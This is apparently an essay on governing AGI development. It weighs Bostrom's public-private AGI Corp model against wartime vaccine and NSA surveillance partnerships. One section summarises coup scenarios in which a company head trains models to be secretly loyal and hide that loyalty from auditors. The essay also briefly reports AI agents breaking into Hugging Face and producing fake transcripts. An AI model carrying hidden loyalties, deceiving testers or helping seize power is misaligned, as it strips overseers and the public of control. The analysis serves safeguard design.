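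Those figures are about wealth, and wide ownership does not guarantee wide control. AGI Corp might have three classes of shares, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, with the 1,000-vote shares going to the founders. If those made up 1 percent of all shares and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would cast 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom says his vote numbers are only illustrative and that voting rights should ideally be spread widely too. But he notes that a few people hold the controlling stakes in Alphabet and Meta, even though anyone can invest in them.

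An international project modeled on CERN would share the benefits more widely than a national one. It would also need a great deal of public money and a treaty that would be slow to negotiate, and Bostrom shares Belfield's worry about spies. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that the satellite consortium is a better precedent because AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses. Bostrom finds Intelsat closer to his own model, since its members held shares and earned a return. But its members were countries, and he wants private investors as well. Intelsat also faced competition from a rival system built by the Soviet Union and its allies. Bostrom admits that a project run by governments might seem more legitimate, and that other countries might prefer one whose profits the United States did not tax.

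His legal argument is that American property rights last longer than American international agreements. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed during the war that their countries would keep cooperating fully on atomic energy afterwards. The 1946 law that created the Atomic Energy Commission cut Britain off anyway, and Britain had to develop its own bomb. American courts apply a later act of Congress even when it conflicts with a ratified treaty. The Fifth Amendment, by contrast, requires due process and just compensation when the government takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue under it.

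But compensation protects the value of an investment, not the owner's control over it. A government that paid a fair price for AGI Corp would still get the weights. In one of Bostrom's own examples, the United States seized the Black Hills from the Sioux in the 1870s in breach of a treaty, and in 1980 the Supreme Court awarded them $100 million. They have refused the money because they want the land. Compensation would likewise fail to address the concerns of an AI company that objected to what a president meant to do with its models.

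### Who gains from the plan

Bostrom's paper also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where several readers objected to it. One had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic for fear of encouraging a dangerous technology. The company was then worth $1 billion, less than a thousandth of its value at the November listing. This reader thought founders and early investors had made a catastrophe more likely, and objected to a plan that would legitimize their enormous wealth and influence over the future.

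Bostrom answered that these people had invested their time and money under the existing rules, so there should be a presumption against confiscating the proceeds afterwards. Governments could still tax them. He suggested, for example, an extra 10 percentage points on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion, though a tax approaching 100 percent would be incompatible with the model. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about money, and a government could set the threshold much lower. It does not address the complaint about influence, because the founders would keep their votes after paying the tax.

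A second reader argued that the people who run a company can use it for their own ends even when millions of others own it. The reader accused xAI, for example, of biasing its chatbot Grok toward the Republican Party. In future, the builders of a superintelligence might make it serve them ahead of the other shareholders. Bostrom replied that government officials and heads of charities abuse their positions too, so critics would have to show that companies are worse. He doubted that academic research on corruption could settle the matter. He thought the answer may depend on whether one trusts the likely leaders of AI companies more than the people who would run a government project. That may be true, but trust in particular people is an uncomfortable basis for a lasting institution, because the people in charge will change.

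A third reader thought the plan amounted to letting the companies do as they liked, and saw nothing in it to stop one of them from trying to take over the world with its AGI.

### What a second veto is worth

Bostrom rejected this reading, since the government would regulate the companies and might form a partnership with them. He argued that the model has two vetoes, because the company can decline to build or deploy a system and the government can forbid it. In a Manhattan-style project, only the government has a veto. He thought the second veto might also help prevent power grabs, but called the issue complicated.

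A hypothetical example can show how much the second veto might be worth. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the government would go along with some abuse of power, such as using a model to rig an election, and the same chance that the company would. The risk of abuse in a project run by the government alone is then 10 percent.

The risk for a hybrid depends on whether the company and the government must both agree or one is enough, and on how often they are willing at the same time. Let *p* be each party's chance of being willing and *r* the correlation between them, which is 0 if their willingness is independent and 1 if they are always willing together. The chance that both are willing is *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*), and the chance that at least one is willing is 2*p* minus that amount.

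| Correlation *r* | Chance that the company goes along if the government is willing | Risk if both must agree | Risk if either can act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 10% | 10% |

If the company and the government must both agree and their choices are independent, the hybrid is ten times safer than the state project. At a correlation of 0.5 it is not quite twice as safe, and if the two always make the same choice, the second veto adds no safety. If either can act alone, sharing control is less safe than leaving it with one party, unless the two always make the same choice.

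A partner can be useful without being very trustworthy. If the company had a 30 percent chance of going along, independent of the government's 10 percent chance, requiring both to agree would cut the risk to 3 percent. If either could act alone, the risk would be 37 percent.

Joint consent works only if it covers every way of committing the abuse. Suppose the official route needs both parties, but the company also has a secret route of its own. If the company is willing 10 percent of the time, the risk is 10 percent, however closely its willingness correlates with the government's. So the value of Bostrom's second veto depends on whether a company or a government could seize power without the other's help.

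### How a company's head might seize power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how each might do it. Even a small group, like the ten soldiers who carried out Ghana's 1981 coup, has always needed other soldiers not to intervene, and in established democracies they seldom stand aside. AI that could replace soldiers and officials would remove this obstacle. The scenarios assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, well beyond anything that existed when the report came out.

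The scenarios are invented. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) reasonably says that arguments like this should explain why the available means of correction would fail, not merely point to concentrated power. Davidson and colleagues partly meet this standard, because they also list the safeguards a plotter would have to get past.

In the main scenario for a company, the chief executive replaces the human researchers with AI systems that follow orders, then tells those systems to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model passes the loyalty on to its successors, and eventually the armed forces buy drones or robots that run on one of them. The loyalty stays hidden until the executive orders a coup.

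The executive's own staff could refuse to help or report him, which is why he replaces them early. Several people could review logs of what the company's AI does. Outside auditors could search the model for hidden loyalties, but they would also need access to its training data and code. The armed forces could buy from several developers, so that he could not succeed by compromising one company's systems alone.

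The government could use its veto only late in this sequence, when officials inspect the drones before buying them. By then the loyalty might be several model generations old, and the models might be able to pass the tests. If the company never sold the model at all, the government might have no purchase to veto. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that companies could acquire abilities associated with states, including advanced cyberweapons, through models they use only internally, without the democratic checks that apply to a state. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also running in an internal test.

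Davidson and colleagues describe another route that would be harder to hide. A company automates its own work, earns trillions of dollars, and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the company's head orders the factories to make small armed drones. The safeguard is to inspect any factory that could quickly switch to making weapons, whatever it makes now.

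### How a head of state might do it

A president already has legal authority over the armed forces. Davidson and colleagues imagine a crisis in which the military rushes to buy autonomous weapons. The developers train the weapons to obey both the law and the commander in chief, but nobody specifies which comes first if the two conflict. The president could also demand sole access to the most advanced models on grounds of national security, then use them to find legal loopholes, spread propaganda, or hack the military's own systems.

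*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes another restraint on governments, besides the refusal of orders, that automation would weaken. A government cannot treat its soldiers and police too badly, because they could overthrow it or let others do so.

The president would have to defeat different safeguards than a chief executive would. Each commander could be limited to a small group of weapons, or large operations could require approval from several people, with a court able to veto unlawful orders. Developers could train models to refuse illegal commands. Contracts could restrict how officials use the models, and Davidson and colleagues point out that a government cannot change a supplier's terms by itself.

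The company's veto matters most here, because a president without a laboratory of his own needs a supplier. But the veto only works if the company can survive refusing. If the president can ruin it for doing so, he can in practice act alone. Bostrom describes how much control Washington already has over defense contractors such as Lockheed Martin. It is their main customer, decides who gets a security clearance, places its own employees in their plants, and can compel them to fill its orders first. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 showed that refusing can hurt an AI company too.

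### Which case real arrangements resemble

When a government wants to use a company's model, real arrangements fairly closely resemble joint consent, where both must agree. When the company uses the model internally, they resemble an arrangement in which the company can act alone, unless someone from outside is watching.

Parts of Bostrom's plan would bring the government and the company closer together. A government that subsidized AGI Corp, held its shares and suppressed its competitors would have much to lose if the company failed, and the company would have much to lose by offending the government. He notes that defense contractors protect themselves by lobbying and hiring former officials, which also brings the two sides together. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that when governments gain control over computing power, corporations may try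 to use the state's power for their own ends.

It is also hard to make a veto both informed and independent. Bostrom expects AI to advance too fast for ordinary regulation, so he suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, officials working inside the company, or a permanent oversight board. Officials who work there every day are much more likely to notice a secret project, but they are also more likely to adopt the company's views. With the invented numbers, having them there is still worthwhile, because closing the company's secret route cuts the risk from 10 percent to 5.5 percent even if the correlation rises from 0 to 0.5 as a result.

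Parties with different interests could reduce the correlation. Foreign shareholders and charities might object to an abuse that suited both Washington and the company's managers, provided their shares carried enough votes. Davidson and colleagues would add legislative committees, courts and, ideally, allied governments. If a state insists on centralizing AI development, they prefer a public-private partnership to nationalization, as Bostrom does. But they would rather avoid a single project altogether, and AGI Corp would be a single project. If it had a long lead, it might be the only organization able to check its models for hidden loyalties.

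Having several companies solves that problem but weakens the companies' veto over the state, because a president could take an improper request to whichever supplier was most willing. If each of five companies had an independent 10 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one would agree is 41 percent. If the government also had a 10 percent chance of being willing, the risk that it is willing and finds a partner is about 4 percent, compared with 1 percent with only one company. A rule that no single supplier may provide enough autonomous weapons for a coup would restore much of the veto, since the president would then need several companies to agree.

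## Operation Warp Speed: public money and private vaccine makers

Operation Warp Speed, the United States' 2020 partnership with vaccine makers, had the kind of double veto that Bostrom wants for AI. A Covid-19 vaccine could reach the public only if its maker applied for permission and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal drug regulator, granted it. The Department of Defense and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced the partnership on May 15. The FDA authorized the first vaccine 210 days later, on December 11, and the second a week after that.

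Developing a vaccine typically takes ten years or longer, according to HSToday. These two vaccines took less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus, which GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes as considerably faster than any earlier vaccine in the United States. This is as strong a case as any for the claim that hybrids combine public purpose with private speed.

### How the government bought time

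Vaccine makers normally run clinical trials in sequence. A phase 1 trial checks safety in fewer than 100 volunteers, phase 2 involves up to a few hundred, and phase 3 can involve thousands. Each phase costs more than the one before, and two companies told GAO that they wait for results partly to limit their losses.

The government took over much of the financial risk. It had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020 and at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021, mostly to six companies, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021). This let the companies overlap their trial phases and start making doses in bulk before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Some also ran animal studies alongside human trials, which loosened normal practice. But all of them collected early safety data from small groups before starting large trials, and the two vaccines authorized in December 2020 were each about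 95 percent effective. Most of the time saved was probably time the companies would otherwise have spent waiting for results before risking more money.

Officials backed vaccines using three technologies, two of which no vaccine licensed in the United States had used, to raise the chance that at least one would work. If, for illustration, each of six candidates had an independent 30 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 88 percent. If the two candidates using each technology always succeeded or failed together, it would be 66 percent. If all six used the same technology and always succeeded or failed together, it would be 30 percent. Officials expected some of the money to buy nothing. AstraZeneca and Sanofi, whose first production awards totaled $3 billion, never won US authorization for their COVID-19 vaccines.

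The five rights over an AI model have rough counterparts here:

| Right | Vaccine decision | Who held it |
|---|---|---|
| Train | Design a vaccine and run its trials | The company, though the FDA could halt a trial |
| Inspect | Examine the data and the factories | The FDA, plus program officials inside the factories of every company except Pfizer |
| Release | Put the vaccine into use | The company and the FDA together |
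| Set uses | Decide who gets doses first | The program divided doses among the states, which set their own priorities with federal advice |
| Stop | Withdraw the vaccine | The company or the FDA, each acting alone |

The arrangement was cautious because a vaccine needed two signatures for release but only one for withdrawal. In April 2021 the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended pausing the Janssen vaccine after six reports of a rare type of blood clot.

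The state also gave practical help. Army engineers oversaw construction at factories, and the State Department hurried visas for technicians. Officials used the Defense Production Act to put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts, so suppliers had to fill the vaccine makers' orders first.

The partnership did worse at making and delivering doses. It aimed for 300 million, with the first ready by January 2021. By the end of that month, companies had released 63.7 million. States often didn't know how many doses they would receive. GAO had urged HHS in September 2020 to set a date for a national distribution plan.

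### Moderna and Pfizer

Two companies using the same technology got very different deals.

| | Moderna | Pfizer |
|---|---|---|
| US development money | $430 million (April 2020) | None |
| First order | 100 million doses (August 2020) | 100 million doses (July 2020) |
| Price per dose | $12.25, plus $3 for authorization by January 31, 2021 | $19.50 |
| When the government paid | As Moderna reached milestones, even without authorization | On delivery, after authorization |
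| Officials in the factory | Yes | No |
| Right to have another firm make the vaccine if the company quit | Yes | No |

Moderna's price looks much lower than Pfizer's because it leaves out the development award and a bonus that Moderna earned. The award works out at $4.30 for each of the first 100 million doses, and including both brings the total to $19.55 per dose, almost exactly Pfizer's price. The comparison is rough because the development money also helped to produce later doses. Still, the main differences between the two deals were who would lose money if the vaccine failed and how much the government could see.

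Moderna had never brought a product to market and needed cash early. Pfizer could pay for its own trials, though its partner BioNTech received up to €375 million from the German government. Pfizer's vaccine won authorization first, so a rich company evidently did not need American development money to be fast, and it may not have needed the advance order either. Moderna would probably have been slower without public money, though this can't be tested.

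Funding vaccine development also gave the government some influence over the companies. Defense officials told GAO that they could not get Pfizer to let another manufacturer make its vaccine because the government had played no part in developing it. The other five companies allowed this only if they chose to stop production or went bankrupt, not if they raised their prices, had quality problems, or made fewer doses than the government wanted. Officials relied on competition among the vaccine makers to keep prices down.

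Like Pfizer, frontier AI developers do not need government grants for development, since a company can raise $81 billion from investors. A government that wants inspectors inside these companies will have to require them by law or offer something investors can't, such as protection from foreign spies.

### The pledge and the two months

President Trump wanted a vaccine before the November 3, 2020 election. Polls at the time suggested that most Americans expected him to make the FDA authorize one without enough evidence, according to Roll Call's *FDA releases high coronavirus vaccine standards despite White House resistance* (2020).

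On September 8 nine chief executives, including those of all six companies in the program, signed a pledge printed in Merck's *Biopharma Leaders Unite to Stand with Science* (2020). They promised to apply for authorization only after a phase 3 trial that met regulators' requirements had shown their vaccine to be safe and effective. News that AstraZeneca had paused a trial for safety reasons broke hours later, according to Law360's *Big Pharma CEOs Vow No Shortcuts On COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020).

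A joint promise makes it easier to wait, because each company has less reason to fear that a rival will apply early. The executives also had a commercial motive for caution, since people refuse vaccines they distrust. But they set no minimum follow-up period and could still apply before their trials ended. They also relied on the FDA's standards, so the promise would have meant much less if the White House could lower those standards.

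The FDA wanted companies to follow their phase 3 volunteers for a median of two months after the last dose, so that at least half had been observed for that long. Krause and Gruber (2020), who both worked in the FDA's vaccine office, explained why in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. Harmful reactions plausibly linked to a vaccine generally begin within six weeks, so two months of follow-up leaves time to notice and study them. It also gives some sign of whether protection fades almost immediately. For a full license, the agency generally requires at least six months of safety data.

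The FDA did not treat the standard as exact. Peter Marks, the head of its vaccine division, said that a median of seven weeks would not be a problem (Mezher, 2020, *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House*).

Two months would push any authorization past the election. In 2022 the Democratic-led House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis published testimony from Stephen Hahn, who was FDA commissioner during the dispute. Hahn said that Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, and other officials had objected to the two months. He said he had opposed any change because the press would report it and public confidence in vaccines would fall further.

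The guidance was held up for more than three weeks. On October 6 the FDA put its advice to companies into briefing papers for a public meeting of its outside advisers. Hahn told the White House the papers were coming but did not ask for approval. Later that day Meadows called to say the formal guidance could go out, and Trump attacked the guidance on Twitter as a "political hit job".

Two unnamed officials denied that anyone had blocked the guidance and said it had only gone through review, according to GBH's *FDA releases long-awaited COVID-19 vaccine guidance* (2020). But a senior official had already confirmed the block to the Associated Press and argued that there was "no clinical or medical reason" for the two-month requirement, according to the AP report in WHYY's *FDA discloses vaccine guidelines blocked by White House*.

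The FDA had already told each company what it expected, so publication changed little for them. But publication let anyone see whether the agency kept to its standard. The FDA also committed to holding a public meeting of its advisers before authorizing any vaccine.

Pfizer applied for authorization on November 20, when more than a thousand Americans a day were dying of Covid-19. An earlier authorization would have saved some lives, though few doses were ready. It could also have led to many more deaths than it prevented if people had then refused the vaccine.

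### How separate the regulator was

The FDA did not run Operation Warp Speed or choose its candidates, so it lost nothing when one of them failed. The Atomic Energy Commission, by contrast, both promoted nuclear reactors and judged their safety. But the FDA belongs to HHS, one of the two departments in the partnership, and the president appoints and can dismiss its commissioner.

Political pressure did sometimes work. In August 2020 Trump accused the FDA of stalling on convalescent plasma, a treatment made from the blood of recovered patients. Officials at the National Institutes of Health thought the evidence was too weak to authorize it. According to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, the FDA authorized plasma on August 23, the day before the Republican convention, and its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, grossly misstated the data at a press conference. He later apologized.

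The FDA resisted pressure over hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Trump had promoted. It revoked the drug's emergency authorization in June, and in August it rejected a new request that a White House volunteer had secretly drafted for a hospital group to submit.

Vaccines had protections that plasma lacked. HHS had requested the plasma authorization, so no company had to agree to it. Outside advisers did not debate the plasma data in public first, and there were no results from a large randomized trial, which officials would have found hard to misstate. To get an early vaccine, the president would have had to persuade both the regulator and at least one company that had publicly promised to wait.

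### Contracts the public could not see

The program was less open about its spending. By the end of 2020, about $8.8 billion of the roughly $13 billion had gone through "other transaction agreements", flexible contracts exempt from some federal contracting rules.

GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021) reports that the Defense Department had awarded $7.2 billion in this way to members of a consortium for the pandemic response as a whole. One firm, Advanced Technology International, managed these awards. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2021) explains that only members could see the contracts and bid for them, and that agencies did not have to report which members received the money. Someone searching federal spending records for a vaccine maker might therefore have found only Advanced Technology International.

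Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), a group that campaigns for access to medicines, obtained some of the Covid-19 agreements through freedom of information requests. KEI (2020) found that four of them limited or removed rights that the public normally gets in return for research money, such as the government's free license to use inventions it funds.

The agencies chose these contracts because they were quick. Poor disclosure was a side effect, not a way to hide the payments from an enemy. GAO could read the vaccine contracts and published their main terms in April 2021, but by then the government had already ordered 1.2 billion doses. If a government classified its contracts with AI companies, the public might never see even their main terms.

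### What carries over to AI

A vaccine trial shows clearly how well a vaccine works by comparing how many people fall ill in the vaccinated and placebo groups. AI has no equivalent test. Testers can measure whether a model can carry out a particular cyberattack, but the model may behave differently after release, and some of OpenAI's agents produced fake transcripts during the Hugging Face incident. An AI regulator would struggle to set a standard as simple as two months of follow-up, so the public would find it harder to notice if a president made the regulator relax it.

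Funding several developers at once is also riskier with AI than with vaccines. The government needed only one or two of the vaccines it funded to work, and the FDA kept the failures off the market. With AI, a single failure could outweigh several successes. If six developers each had an independent 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 26 percent.

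The vaccine makers were rivals, but any company's success helped everyone. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, hostility between the companies would be close to zero, so even a small lead would let the leading company take full precautions. Governments that expect a rival's AI to defeat their armies are much more hostile to each other than the vaccine makers were.

Operation Warp Speed provides little evidence about power concentration. Owning a vaccine does not let anyone avoid an election, although Trump hoped that having one would help him win reelection. The partnership was also temporary, while a government that came to depend on frontier AI would have no obvious date for ending its partnership with the developers.

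Operation Warp Speed is also a poor guide to the risk of theft, because a stolen vaccine is not a weapon, and copying one would probably have saved lives. The FDA could therefore let outside experts discuss trial results in public. An AI regulator would have to keep more of its evidence secret, and officials can more easily ignore advisers who meet in private, as happened to Oppenheimer's committee in 1950.

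A regulator outside the partnership is the feature most worth copying, but Operation Warp Speed did not have to create one because the FDA already had experienced reviewers and the legal power to reject a vaccine. CAISI tests AI models by agreement and cannot block a release. Companies must also submit their plans to the FDA before testing a vaccine on people, and the agency can halt a trial at any point. An AI regulator would need this power over testing even more, because a model under test can harm outsiders, while an experimental vaccine can hurt only the volunteers who take it.

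## Telephone companies and secret US surveillance after 2001

On October 4, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized a surveillance program that allowed the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to collect calls and emails on American soil without the court orders that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) normally requires. Telephone companies supplied much of the material, and very few people outside the government knew about the program. Unlike Operation Warp Speed, it had no regulator outside the partnership and no public standard.

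Most of what the public knows comes from two official reviews. Congress told the inspectors general (internal watchdogs) of five agencies to examine the program, and they published their findings in the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (Offices of Inspectors General, 2009). The other review, a secret draft by the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2009), became public in June 2013 through Edward Snowden's leaks. The draft is unfinished in parts and refers to the companies as A to G, but it was written with access to the NSA's records of its dealings with them.

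### What the NSA asked for

The authorization covered the content of calls and emails and their metadata, which is information such as which number called which, when, and for how long. To collect content, the NSA needed probable cause to link one of the people communicating to Afghanistan or to terrorism, and it limited itself to communications with at least one end abroad. It collected metadata in bulk, then searched it for a suspect's contacts and, usually, the contacts of those contacts. If everyone called 100 different numbers, a search starting from one suspect would reach about 10,000 people.

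The NSA needed the companies because most international calls pass through a small number of switches. Companies A, B and C gave it access to about 81 percent of the calls into and out of the United States. Companies A and B had offered to help before the president authorized the surveillance. Company B had noticed odd patterns in domestic calling records around the attacks and offered the records to the NSA, which had no authority to accept them and suggested giving them to the FBI instead. Once the NSA had its new authority, it told companies that taking part was voluntary.

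| Company | Share of international calls | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A | 39% | Agreed in October 2001; supplied calls, emails, call records and Internet metadata |
| B | 28% | Agreed in October 2001; supplied the same four things |
| C | 14% | Agreed in October 2001; supplied calls, a few months of selected call records, and emails and Internet metadata from 2005 |
| D | Not given | Supplied a small amount of email content in 2003 |
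| E | Not given | Chief executive agreed in February 2002 to help with security for the Salt Lake City Olympics; general counsel later decided against it |
| F | Not given | Asked for a letter from the Attorney General; stayed out because of liability |
| G | Not given | General counsel wanted an outside lawyer's opinion; the NSA dropped the request |

No published figure shows what each company earned. The NSA spent about $146 million on the program from fiscal 2002 to 2006, including $102 million to collect content and metadata. Even if Companies A, B and C had received all of the $102 million, each would have averaged about $7 million a year, a small sum for companies that carried so much of the country's international traffic. Money was probably not their main reason for agreeing. The NSA told them in letters that their help could prevent another attack, which was easy to believe in October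 2001.

### The assurance the companies relied on

The companies had already begun to help when the government sent them the first letters on October 16, 2001. The letters stated that the president had authorized the assistance and that the Attorney General, John Ashcroft, agreed it was legal. Ashcroft had approved the program the day he learned of it. The Justice Department's first legal opinion on the program dates from November 2, more than two weeks after the letters.

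One lawyer, John Yoo, did the legal analysis without his supervisor's knowledge until he left the department in May 2003. Yoo argued that Congress had not meant FISA to restrict the president's power over national security. He did not mention a section that allows 15 days of surveillance without a warrant after a declaration of war, which suggests that the law applies in wartime. He also inaccurately described some of what the NSA was collecting, and Ashcroft later wrote that he had been approving the program based on a misimpression.

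The companies therefore trusted the Attorney General, as did the NSA, and he trusted a memo that was wrong about the facts. The NSA's lawyers twice asked to see the legal opinion, but David Addington, the vice president's counsel, refused. Some NSA staff broke the terms of the authorization because Addington would not let them read it.

The president had to renew the program about every 45 days, but this was a weaker safeguard than it seems. Each renewal rested on an assessment of the terrorist threat, and the analysts who wrote these "scary memos" understood that finding a threat would probably keep the program going. No intelligence director ever declined to sign a memo.

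Companies could still refuse, as E, F and G show, but secrecy left them without the means to make an informed decision. When Company G asked for independent legal advice, the NSA decided that telling one more lawyer was too risky. A company could take part on the government's word, or ask to check it and lose the invitation. Refusing also protected few customers, because the government needed only some of the companies.

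An AI developer could know even less than the telephone companies, which ran the equipment and so at least knew what they were handing over. A developer whose model runs on classified government computers might not see what officials use it for, which would make a contract term like Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans hard to enforce.

### Qwest

The best-known refusal came from Qwest, the main local telephone company in 14 western states. In May 2006 USA Today reported that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had given the NSA their customers' call records and that Qwest had not. Verizon and BellSouth denied it, and the newspaper later said it could not confirm that those two had contracts with the NSA to supply records in bulk. Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's chief executive until June 2002, said through his lawyer that he had asked whether the NSA had a warrant or other legal authority,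 and that he refused when he learned that the agency had neither and did not want to go to the FISA court.

In 2007 a jury convicted Nacchio of insider trading for selling shares when he knew that Qwest was likely to miss its financial targets, and a judge sentenced him to six years in prison. In court papers that became public that October, he claimed that the NSA had first approached Qwest in February 2001, before the attacks, and that the government withheld valuable secret contracts after he refused. He argued that he had reason to be optimistic about the company because he had expected those contracts. The trial judge excluded most of the classified evidence, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2009.

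No court has decided whether the government retaliated against Qwest. Nacchio had an obvious motive to claim that it did, and the officials who could contradict him had a duty to keep quiet.

Company E may be Qwest because Qwest served Salt Lake City, but this is only a guess. If it is right, the story is less heroic, since Nacchio would have agreed to help the NSA with the February 2002 Olympics, and Qwest's general counsel would have turned the agency down after Nacchio left.

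### The objection from inside the government

The first objection that changed the program came from the Justice Department. Yoo's successors, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith, found the faults in his memos, and by March 2004 they had concluded that the bulk collection of Internet metadata was illegal. Ashcroft was in the hospital, and his deputy, James Comey, who was acting in his place, would not approve a renewal.

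On the evening of March 10, two of the president's closest aides, Alberto Gonzales and Andrew Card, took the renewal to Ashcroft in intensive care. According to Comey, Ashcroft repeated the legal objections and told them that Comey was now the Attorney General. Bush renewed the program anyway the next day, and Gonzales, the White House counsel, certified that it was legal. Comey, Goldsmith and Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI, drafted resignation letters. Bush then backed down, and the NSA stopped collecting Internet metadata in bulk on March 26. In July the FISA court issued an order that let the NSA resume the collection with essentially the same authority.

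The companies' one clue that something was wrong came in the letters of March 12, when the NSA wrote that the president's counsel had approved the program. Earlier letters had named the Attorney General. Companies A, B and C went on supplying calls until January 2007. Comey and Mueller could threaten a scandal because they knew what the program did and why it might be illegal, whereas the companies' managers knew only that a different official had approved it.

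Members of Congress who knew about the program did not stop it either. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, said none of those he briefed ever suggested ending it. Gonzales said congressional leaders agreed on March 10 that it should continue, but three of them, including Nancy Pelosi, later denied reaching any such consensus.

### Disclosure and immunity

The New York Times revealed the wiretapping on December 16, 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the government's request. The publicity soon led one company to tell the NSA that it no longer wanted to supply call records on the president's authority alone and would rather have a court compel it. The FISA court issued the first such order in May 2006. The company could have asked for a court order in 2001, but it faced much less risk while its customers didn't know what it was doing.

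Customers sued the telephone companies. *In re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation* (FindLaw), an appeals court's opinion, covers 33 suits against AT&T, Verizon, Sprint and other companies. Congress responded with the FISA Amendments Act of 2008, which requires a court to dismiss a suit against a company, even if the surveillance was unlawful, when the Attorney General certifies one of several facts. One such fact is that the company had a written request stating that the president had authorized the surveillance and that officials had determined it to be lawful. The judge checks only whether substantial evidence supports the certification, and may have to keep that evidence secret.

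The Senate's intelligence committee thought that companies might refuse lawful requests if they had to defend these suits. It also doubted that private parties should bear the burden of a dispute over the government's conduct. This is a fair point, because the companies could not have checked the legal argument. But fear of lawsuits was also the main reason companies were cautious. It kept Company F out and led Company C to demand a written directive from the Attorney General in 2003. A company that receives a similar letter today has reason to expect that Congress will protect it if the letter turns out to be wrong.

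A federal judge dismissed the suits against the companies in 2009, and the appeals court upheld their immunity in December 2011. The law did not bar claims against the government, and Rozenshtein (2011), in *Ninth Circuit Upholds Telecom Immunity for Warrantless Wiretapping*, reported that the same court revived one such suit, *Jewel v. National Security Agency*, on the same day. A judge had dismissed it in 2010 because the customers had not shown that the surveillance affected them personally, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Jewel v. National Security Agency*. It failed again on much the same ground, because the evidence the customers needed was a state secret, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it in 2022. Neither the companies nor the government was held liable in these suits, although moving responsibility to the government had seemed reasonable in 2008.

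The law also replaced voluntary help with orders. Yahoo had refused to comply with an order under a temporary 2007 law and challenged it before the FISA court. It lost, and the government sought a fine of $250,000 for each day of further delay. The public did not learn of the threatened fine until 2014.

### The government's defense

Officials had a serious argument for the program. The NSA watched foreign threats abroad and the FBI watched threats at home, but no one was clearly responsible for foreign threats entering the United States. Getting a FISA order took four to six weeks on average, and even an emergency order took a day or more, while a suspect could change telephone numbers in minutes. Hayden told the Senate that the program would almost certainly have located two of the September 11 hijackers.

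The NSA also had internal controls. About 92 percent of the telephone numbers and email addresses whose content it targeted were foreign, and its inspector general found no evidence of intentional misuse. Nothing in either review suggests that officials used the program against political opponents. Court orders slowed the work. When content collection came under FISA court orders in January 2007, the number of foreign targets fell from 11,000 to 3,000, and Congress soon loosened the rules. The 2008 law let the government intercept more international communications than it had under the part of the program that Bush had acknowledged.

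That last fact helps the defense less than it seems to, because it suggests the president could have asked Congress for the power in 2001. The NSA's general counsel wrote to the White House about amending FISA nine days after the attacks. The agency's inspector general could not establish why the idea was not pursued, but found anecdotal evidence that officials feared a public debate would reveal intelligence methods.

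The reviews found limited evidence that the program was effective. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that it had value in some investigations but generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work, and that most of its leads had no connection to terrorism. Mueller still defended it, arguing that the FBI has to follow every lead. The CIA's inspector general could not reach a conclusion because the agency had not tracked what the program contributed. Secrecy was partly to blame, since few working-level analysts had clearance and many could not tell which reports came from the program. Some successes may remain classified.

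### The 2015 reform

The NSA went on collecting telephone records in bulk under orders from the FISA court, which renewed them about every 90 days after hearing only from the government. The orders set privacy rules for handling the records (U.S. government, 2009), but the NSA broke them. In early 2009 the court learned that the agency had been checking new records against a list of about 17,800 phone numbers, only about 1,900 of which met the required standard of suspicion. No company challenged an order until after the program became public.

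That happened in June 2013, when the Guardian published one of the orders, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Wake-Up Call* (2015) recounts. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it had found no case in which the telephone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation into a threat to the United States. The board also considered the program illegal, though two of its five members disagreed.

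The government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a 2001 law that let it demand records relevant to a terrorism investigation. It argued that all telephone records were relevant because some might reveal a terrorist's contacts. On May 7, 2015, a federal appeals court in New York rejected this argument. The judges held that Congress had not authorized the program, but they did not decide whether it was constitutional and did not order it to stop, according to Justia's *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015).

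Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act less than four weeks later. The companies kept the records, as they already did for billing, and the government could no longer take them all. It had to choose a specific number or account and show the FISA court reasonable grounds to suspect that the number or account was linked to international terrorism. If the court agreed, the company searched its own records and handed over those of the target's contacts and of their contacts. The law also allowed outside lawyers to argue before the court in important cases.

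This arrangement divided control among an agency that proposes a search, a court that approves it and a company that carries it out. The company could challenge an order but could not refuse one just because it disapproved. An agency that wanted to misuse the records would now have to deceive a court, because it no longer had its own database to search quietly. An equivalent rule for AI would keep the model on its developer's computers and require a court to approve each sensitive use. Intelligence agencies would probably resist, because a developer that ran the searches would learn whom they were investigating.

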